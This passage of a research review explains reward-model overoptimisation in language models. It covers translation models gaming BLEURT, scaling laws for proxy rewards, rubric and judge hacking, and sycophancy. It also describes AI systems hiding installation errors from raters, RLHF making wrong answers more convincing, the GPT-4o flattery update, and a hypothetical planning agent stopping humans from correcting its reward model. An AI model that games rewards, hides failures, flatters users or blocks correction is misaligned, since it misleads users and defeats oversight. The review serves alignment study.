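| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

COMET is another metric fitted to human ratings, and it can fall by more than 100% because its scores can be negative. The model that optimised BLEURT had stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same slightly garbled German hotel review, which praised the location and the helpful staff, and for another 386 it produced that review with one letter capitalised. BLEURT gave this review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when the reference was "a".

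Yan, Wang and colleagues trace the failure to two causes. The translation data contained many similar hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce. BLEURT gave these sentences high scores, possibly because its own training data came from related collections with the same imbalance. Training against BARTScore, which is based on another model's probabilities, caused a different failure in German-to-English translation, where the model repeated "Mallorca!" over and over. The researchers suggest that this kind of score favours text that is easy to generate.

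BLEURT did not cause this collapse in translation into English, and COMET and BERTScore did not cause it in the cases above. The collapse was also gradual. From English to German, BLEURT peaked after 5,750 training steps, and COMET rose with it early in training. A developer who stopped at that early stage would have seen two metrics fitted to human ratings rising, which suggested that the model was improving, although BLEU was already falling.

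Two constraints prevented the collapse in English to German. One mixed the BLEURT objective with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the model for predicting each token of the human translation. When BLEURT had 40% or 60% of the weight, BLEU held steady while the metrics fitted to human ratings improved. The other constraint optimised BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET. Yan, Wang and colleagues checked for repetition by measuring the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when every sentence is different. It was 6.58 for the model trained on BLEURT alone. For both combinations and the human translations, it was 11.55, the maximum for 3,003 sentences.

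These repairs look effective, but they have been tested only with other automatic metrics. Yan, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reveal a defect that all the metrics share.

### Metric bias when the model stays the same

Minimum Bayes risk decoding can also use a metric such as BLEURT to choose among translations. It doesn't change the model, so it can only return translations the model already produces. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this using 128 translations of each sentence, generated by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Choosing with MetricX, a neural metric that estimates errors, gave an average MetricX error score of 0.66, compared with 1.58 for greedy search. Scores on several other neural metrics also improved, but the score on a version of BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1.

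Kovacs and colleagues then asked people to mark the errors in translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs. By this measure, choosing with a single metric was no better than greedy search. The team suggests that the method may favour fluent but inaccurate translations. Evaluating the output with a different neural metric would not have revealed the problem, because similar metrics overrated the same translations. Choosing by each candidate's average rank across several metrics produced translations that people rated significantly better than those from greedy search. Earlier studies had found that people preferred single-metric decoding to greedy search, so the human evidence is mixed, but none of it resembles the hotel review.

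Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found a similar bias with a smaller model and 256 candidates per sentence. Choosing translations by BLEURT raised the BLEURT score from 53.8 to 61.1 and lowered BLEU from 23.2 to 21.8, while COMET rose slightly. Comparing each candidate with 256 other translations instead of 4 improved both BLEURT and BLEU. This is consistent with the idea that more optimisation makes things worse, because the extra comparisons made each candidate's score more reliable without adding to the 256 candidates the search could choose from.

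Soetedjo and colleagues propose smoothing the table of pairwise scores, keeping its main patterns and discarding the rest as noise. They report gains on other automatic metrics when a neural metric is used to choose translations, but less success with metrics that count matching words. Smoothing can remove erratic scores, but if a metric consistently overrates one kind of translation, that would create a pattern that smoothing could well preserve.

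### Agents that can plan

Anyone who read the hotel reviews would have known that something was wrong. Developers can use people's ability to notice such errors by continuing to train the reward model on new human judgements while the agent learns, much as in Hibbard's 2004 design. If the agent finds behaviour that the reward model overrates, people give it a lower rating, and training on that rating corrects the error.

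This safeguard may fail if the agent can plan. An agent that can predict the results of its actions can compare plans without carrying them out. It may find a plan that the reward model overrates and that is unlike anything in training, so people would first see the error when the agent acted. Correcting the reward model afterwards would not help if the damage was irreversible. The agent might also predict that people would try to correct the reward model, and a plan that stopped them could score higher still. All this could happen even if people's judgements were perfect, because the error lies in how the reward model extends them to cases that nobody has judged.

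The conclusion depends on how many serious errors a reward model has and whether the agent can find them. More capable reward models may generalise well enough that the plans they score highest are good. Developers could also penalise unfamiliar plans, though this would mean losing some good ones.

Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment supports one step of this argument well. Greedy search and beam-10 returned no empty translations for the 2,169 sentences, so their output did not reveal what an exact search would find. But the exact search worked only because a translation's log-probability falls with every added word. A reward model's score can rise again as an answer continues, so the same method cannot safely discard branches. A planning agent would almost certainly be an approximate optimiser, and the approximate searches that chose among 128 or 256 translations did only limited harm.

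The BLEURT experiment shows that a score fitted to human ratings can have an enormous error and that optimisation can find it. But the translation model found the hotel review by producing translations and having BLEURT score them over thousands of steps, so people had plenty of time to notice. Fresh human judgements should work in that situation. None of these experiments tested the most worrying step of the argument, in which an agent finds such an error by planning alone.

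## How far can a learned reward model be optimised before results get worse?

Answering this question with human judges is expensive because they would have to judge outputs at every stage of optimisation, and small changes in quality take many judgements to detect. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a gold reward model in place of people. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions.

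The researchers had a language model write pairs of answers to the same prompts, and used the gold model's scores to label one answer in each pair as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted all the scores so that the original model averaged zero and a positive gold score meant an improvement.

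### Two fitted curves

Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score R well:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The researchers fitted the positive numbers a and b separately for each method and set of conditions. A larger a makes the early gains bigger, and a larger b makes the decline start earlier. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b), and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so the formula probably doesn't hold for very small changes, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

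For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Take an output that scores higher than a fraction u of the original model's outputs. It wins if the other n − 1 drafts all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the winners, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). Among winners, log u averages −1/n, so

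D_KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.25. The best-of-n formula then gives:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Ten drafts achieve 83% of the greatest possible improvement. The decline after the peak is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of drafts, and it takes about 24 million drafts to lose the whole gain. The decline was much faster in the rare-fault example, where 100,000 draws did worse than one.

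Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They had less success with the proxy score, which rose roughly in line with d but not closely enough for a simple formula to fit it.

### What postpones the decline

Larger reward models were safer to optimise. As the reward model grew, b fell smoothly under both methods, while a hardly changed for reinforcement learning. Doubling b from 0.25 to 0.5 in the example above would make the gold score peak at 0.5 after about six drafts, and 147 drafts would be no better than one.

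More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that threshold, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger reward models did not pass the threshold with noticeably fewer comparisons, though Gao and colleagues say this contradicts other internal findings and may be peculiar to their setup.

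The 2022 experiments produced no clean formula for the effect of data, and they leave open how many comparisons a developer needs to justify a given distance from the original model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* addresses this gap by treating the number of comparisons and the distance as separate budgets.

The size of the language model made little difference to how far it could be optimised before its gold score fell, though a more capable model might be expected to exploit a proxy sooner. Models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

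### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to reach the point where it began to fall. Best-of-n stays close to the original model because it only selects from that model's outputs. In reinforcement learning, each small change builds on the last, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

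A model that began to write "large" wherever it used to write "big" could have a high KL divergence from the original model without being better or worse. A small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows different amounts of optimisation under different methods, and a safe limit for best-of-n is a poor guide to a safe limit for reinforcement learning.

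The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher. Gao and colleagues ran nearly all of these experiments without a KL penalty, because adding one widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

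### What the two coefficients might mean

Gao and colleagues interpret a and b using Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of failure. Regressional failure comes from ordinary independent noise, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall. They therefore measure this failure by the difference between the proxy's slope and a, and attribute b mainly to extremal failure, which occurs on outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. On this reading, larger reward models have a smaller b because they are more robust to unfamiliar outputs. Gao and colleagues also calculate that periodic retraining on fresh comparisons would reduce only the losses associated with b.

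The curves don't establish this interpretation, though it is reasonable. As the researchers acknowledge, noise with a different distribution could also make the gold score fall. The heavy-tailed errors that El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied make it fall even when the errors are independent of quality. Two fitted numbers are not enough to tell whether the score fell because of such noise or because of a failure on unfamiliar outputs.

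### A gold model is not a person

One published example shows how far the gold model can be from human judgement. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 drafts, the proxy chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 drafts, it chose a sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it chose a sentence about a pothole damaging passing vehicles, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Individual prompts are much noisier than the averages, but an experiment scored by the gold model would count the change from sponge to pothole as an improvement.

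The experiment measures only the harm caused by differences between the proxy and the gold model. It leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want, including cases where people choose an answer that merely looks right. The proxies and the gold model also had the same kind of architecture and might share errors, which the gold score would not detect. With real people, the decline could therefore begin earlier than it does in the curves. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results in a second setting, but they warn that the formulas may no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

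### Training without a separate reward model

Some later methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. The best known is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). It starts from the usual objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The model that maximises this objective gives each answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where r is the reward. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. Developers can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the formula and adjust them until they fit people's choices.

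Overoptimisation can occur even without a separate score to exploit, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each. The win rate, which is how often GPT-4 judged the model's summary better than the one in the dataset, rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was low enough to allow large changes, the models were usually at their best after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest.

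The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because the comparisons cover only the answers in the dataset, so many different models fit them equally well, including some that give high probability to bad answers nobody compared. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy in predicting people's choices had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries.

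Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The rise and fall in win rate therefore seems to be a more general finding than either formula. The win rates came from a language model's judgements, not people's.

### Errors among the best outputs matter most

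In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) study which reward model errors make results worse. They rank the original model's outputs by true quality from 0 to 1 and assume the proxy reorders them without changing the distribution of scores. Training with a KL penalty of strength β then multiplies the probability of an output with proxy score u by a factor proportional to exp(u/β). The KL divergence depends only on β, but the average quality depends on which outputs the proxy ranks highest, because the exponential factor gives those outputs most of the probability.

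Their formula gives a striking result for two proxies that each get half of the range backwards. The last two columns show the average share of the original model's outputs that an optimised output beats:

| Proxy | Random pairs in the right order | At 1.3 nats | At 3.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate throughout | 100% | 90% | 99% |
| Reverses the worse half | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| Reverses the better half | 75% | 60% | 51% |

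The two faulty proxies are equally accurate on random pairs, but one works almost perfectly and the other becomes nearly useless. The proxy that reverses the better half peaks at about 63% near 0.6 nats, then falls back towards the 50% of an unoptimised model. A developer could not tell the two apart by their average accuracy on ordinary comparisons. The theorem assumes that outputs of equal quality always get equal scores, so it leaves out random noise. It also doesn't show where real reward models make their errors.

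To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues used *rubrics*, lists of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A medical rubric might have one criterion for naming the right diagnosis and another for recommending urgent treatment. A language model checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial rubrics. It then compared the two answers that scored highest under a rubric and added or refined criteria based on their differences.

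On pairs of strong answers, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's overall preference 40.3% of the time, with ties counted as errors. Four rounds of refinement using excellent answers raised this to 49.2%. On weaker answers, agreement rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. A model trained on the initial medical rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons with a stronger model, while one trained on rubrics refined with a varied set of excellent answers won 34.4%. In longer training runs with the initial rubrics, results peaked early and then declined rapidly. The refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, the experiment shows that refinement brings a rubric closer to that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

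### Rubrics and language-model judges

A *generative reward model* is a language model that judges an answer in words instead of producing only a number. Such a judge can also have serious faults. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the model being trained ended up producing little more than opening phrases such as "Solution", and the judge kept rewarding them.

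Rubrics are meant to make a judge's task easier by splitting it into specific questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two ways this can fail. The judge may apply the rubric wrongly, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 76–83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92%. The panel played no part in training.

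With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria the judge had just begun to credit were rejected by the whole panel. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. A common error was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

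But a stronger judge did not make up for an incomplete rubric. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points and lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and under 9% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. The omitted qualities fell as the listed ones rose, which is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account of an incomplete objective. The evidence is correlational, though, and comes from model judges and one training run per setting.

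The way a rubric combines its criteria can also make answers worse. Suppose that telling a patient to call an ambulance is worth 3 points and nine minor details are worth 1 point each. An answer that includes every detail but omits the ambulance scores 9 out of 12, while one that mentions the ambulance and five details scores 8. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this kind of failure in training. Under a weighted sum, answers met more of the criteria, but their appropriateness, measured on separate criteria from physicians, fell below that of the untrained model. Requiring answers to meet groups of criteria jointly improved appropriateness without reducing coverage. In medicine and dialogue, changing only how the criteria were combined was enough to affect this drop, but in science their wording also mattered.

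Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to detect the peak without an expensive panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and developers measure how much less probable the same answers are under the model without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end of every run. The measure looks useful for detecting a weak judge, but it cannot be used to find what the rubric leaves out, because the panel score it tracks also depends on the rubric.

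### When a program can be run

Researchers can avoid model judges by studying computer programs, because they can measure a program's success by running it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) begins with a tiny domain in which the task is to find a sequence of four operations, such as "add 1" or "square", that turns given inputs into given outputs. The true score is the share of eight test cases that a program gets right. The proxy was a simple statistical model, trained on 1,000 scored programs per task to predict this share from the operations a program contains, without running it.

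A random program's true score averaged 0.079. Best-of-n selection using the true score raised the average to 0.83 at n = 2,048. When selection used the proxy instead, the proxy score kept rising with n, but the true score peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.10 at n = 2,048, only slightly above the average for a random program.

This collapse did not recur in a larger domain with about ten billion possible programs. There, a weak proxy levelled off at around 0.19, and a stronger one kept improving up to n = 4,096, the largest search tested, where it reached 0.36. Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted that the weak proxy would collapse, and they report that this prediction failed. The stronger proxy still achieved only 59% of what running the programs would have achieved with the same number of drafts, so part of the search was wasted even though results did not get worse.

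A similar pattern appeared when language models judged real Python code without running it. With two drafts to choose from, the weaker judge's choices earned 84% of the score that choosing by test results would have earned. With 32 drafts, they earned 73%. The stronger judge's percentage fell from 86% to 82%, a change small enough to be chance. The best available draft improves as the number of drafts grows, so these percentages can fall even if the chosen code doesn't get worse.

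With reinforcement learning, the real test score did fall in absolute terms. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to write Python, using a simple proxy that they had fitted to 1,600 test results and then left unchanged. The proxy score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The real test score peaked at 0.62 and ended at 0.06, by which time the model was writing useless fragments about 17 tokens long. This was a single run with a deliberately weak proxy. A comparison run trained directly on the test results also fell, from a peak of 0.69 to 0.46, so the faulty proxy may not account for the whole drop.

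## What if the human judgements behind the reward model are wrong?

In the gold-model experiments, the comparisons were correct by definition, but people's comparisons can be wrong. A reward model trained on them can fail by mispredicting which answer people would choose, so that its predictions differ from its *labels*, the recorded choices. It can also fail by correctly predicting that people will choose the worse answer. In that case, the labels differ from what the same people would want if they had full information.

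More data of the same kind makes a reward model match its labels more closely, including their errors. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. From 100 such comparisons, a developer can tell only that the rate is between about 50% and 70%. With 10,000, the range narrows to between 59% and 61%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits the 60% rate scores the longer answer 0.41 points higher, even though the two are equally good. The larger dataset makes the model learn this difference more accurately but doesn't remove it.

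Majority votes have a similar limit. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 78% of the time. But if a persuasive wrong answer cuts each rater's chance of being right to 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, long or agreeable. It also cites a study in which a model trained against a reward model of Stack Exchange users' votes wrote longer answers of lower quality. People can also mistake the appearance of success for success. In 2017, OpenAI researchers used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

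### When raters see only part of what happened

The raters judged the robot hand from a single camera angle. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of situation mathematically. In its main example, an assistant installs software while the rater sees only the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a blank log could mean either that it never tried to install the software or that it tried, failed and hid the error.

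Hiding an error can score higher than avoiding it, as an example with invented numbers shows. A working installation is worth 10 points, no attempt 0, a failure with an error message −5, and a hidden failure −6, because the user takes longer to find it. A quick installation works half the time, while a careful one always works but loses 6 points for the extra time it takes. A rater who sees a blank log thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure, and so values it at −1.2 points.

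| What the assistant does | True average score | Average score as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs carefully | 4 | 4 |
| Installs quickly and reports errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs quickly and hides errors | 2 | 4.4 |

Training on this rater's comparisons favours the policy of hiding errors, which is the worst of the three. Careful installation looks best only if the rater thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that a blank log means a hidden failure. The rater's estimate of 20% may have been reasonable before training, when few assistants hid errors, but training makes it wrong. Lang and colleagues note that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would not make this mistake. They show that with ordinary raters, RLHF would favour whatever looks best, even with unlimited comparisons.

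They also prove that such failures take at least one of two forms. Let J be a policy's true average score and J_obs the average score it appears to have. The two differ by the average overestimate E⁺ and the average underestimate E⁻:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose RLHF chooses a policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse. Its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either the rater overestimates the chosen policy more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or the rater underestimates it less, which they call *overjustification*. Hiding errors is an example of deceptive inflation, which does not require an intention to deceive. Overjustification means performing worse in order to look good. For example, a student might spend a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

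Developers could in principle account for what raters cannot see. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of their toy problems in which ordinary RLHF had chosen a suboptimal action. With an exact model of the rater's beliefs, training found the best action in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, several objectives would have led the rater to make the same choices, so no number of comparisons could have identified the right one.

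### Do raters reward agreement?

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examines whether human judgements encourage it, using 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict people's choices and was right on 71.3% of new comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

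Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then tested harder cases, using 266 common misconceptions. For each, crowdworkers chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception and an answer that corrected it and explained why. The researchers had selected each persuasive answer from 4,096 drafts. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They were judging someone else's conversation, so flattery cannot explain their mistakes. They also had no internet access, which made a convincing falsehood more difficult to check.

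The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It usually scored corrections with explanations above sycophantic answers, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the sycophantic answer scored higher for 95% of all the misconceptions. These figures may reflect mistakes the reward model learned from raters, mistakes of its own, or both.

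Optimising against that reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy the researchers measured when they used best-of-n with up to 32 drafts, but increased two when they used reinforcement learning. They also used the reward model to choose among 4,096 drafts from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred a truthful draft.

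More recent work suggests that raters' preferences explain less of the problem than this might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. They used a language model to grade answers in three datasets, then calculated how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries.

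The margin was often largest where the user's claim was valid. An exception was invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, where the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. The strength of the bias therefore seems to depend on who the raters are and what the developers ask of them.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy on three benchmarks at each stage of training in three open models. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues think that developers' choice of example answers for earlier training may matter more. Some earlier studies had found that RLHF increased sycophancy, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*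 (2026) notes that it was often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or their interaction caused the increase.

This is good evidence that raters are not to blame for most sycophancy, at least in open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their errors can still do harm, because a bias that is weak across ordinary pairs of answers can determine which answer a large search selects, especially if the bias is stronger among the most persuasive answers.

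### Can training on approval mislead evaluators?

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and a more general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its task, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only a few simple tests.

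They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, but approval rose:

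| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before RLHF, so a lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the result.

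Later work casts serious doubt on the question-answering results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models never saw the passages. The question-answering model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, though the team's paper does not mention these restrictions.

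Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model and gave the full passages to both the reward model and the question-answering model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They found that the code also cut short about 30% of the programming tasks, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation.

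The original experiment still shows what can happen when a reward model cannot check the facts, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes people worse judges, because a competent developer would try to give the model and its evaluator enough information. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users.

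### The GPT-4o update

The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not measure how much of the change came from the ratings alone.

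OpenAI's standard tests mostly gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the positive signals from users. Those signals had the same flaw as the new reward, because both depended on whether users liked the answers. A trial of this kind can confirm that training has increased approval without showing whether the answers deserve it.

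OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to offer some users early access. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would probably be a better proxy, because some users come to regret advice they liked at first. But people can remain satisfied with advice that harms them.

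OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a general effect across 14 models. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

### Do better-equipped raters help?

The obvious remedy is to give raters more time, better tools or help from an AI system. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested help from AI at Google DeepMind by asking people to check 1,918 sentences written by an AI model. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, the raters' majority verdict 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority.

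Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing people the fact-checker's evidence raised it further, to 91.3%, but showing them its verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that influenced them most began to do harm.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from AI help in a broader study, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions on topics such as deception, bias and unsafe actions by AI agents. Without help, a majority of three raters was right 62.5% of the time. The figure was 61.7% when raters saw three possible answers from an AI model, and 64.5% when an AI model divided the work into smaller tasks.

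These overall changes are small, but on questions that the AI model answered wrongly, the raters' accuracy fell from about 36% to between 20% and 22% with either kind of help. It rose on questions that the model answered correctly. Help can therefore raise average accuracy while making the labels worse where developers most need them, because people's errors come to match the model's. The comparison does not prove that the help caused the change. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks that both people and AI models find difficult, so results might be better on easier tasks.

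People and the model often made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of them to trust would have been right on 78.0% of the questions, compared with 65.3% for the model alone. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between the two, mostly based on confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each of 260 combinations of task and method, the average result was 0.3 points worse than using the more accurate source alone.

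Replacing human raters with an AI judge can also introduce a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. The team had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

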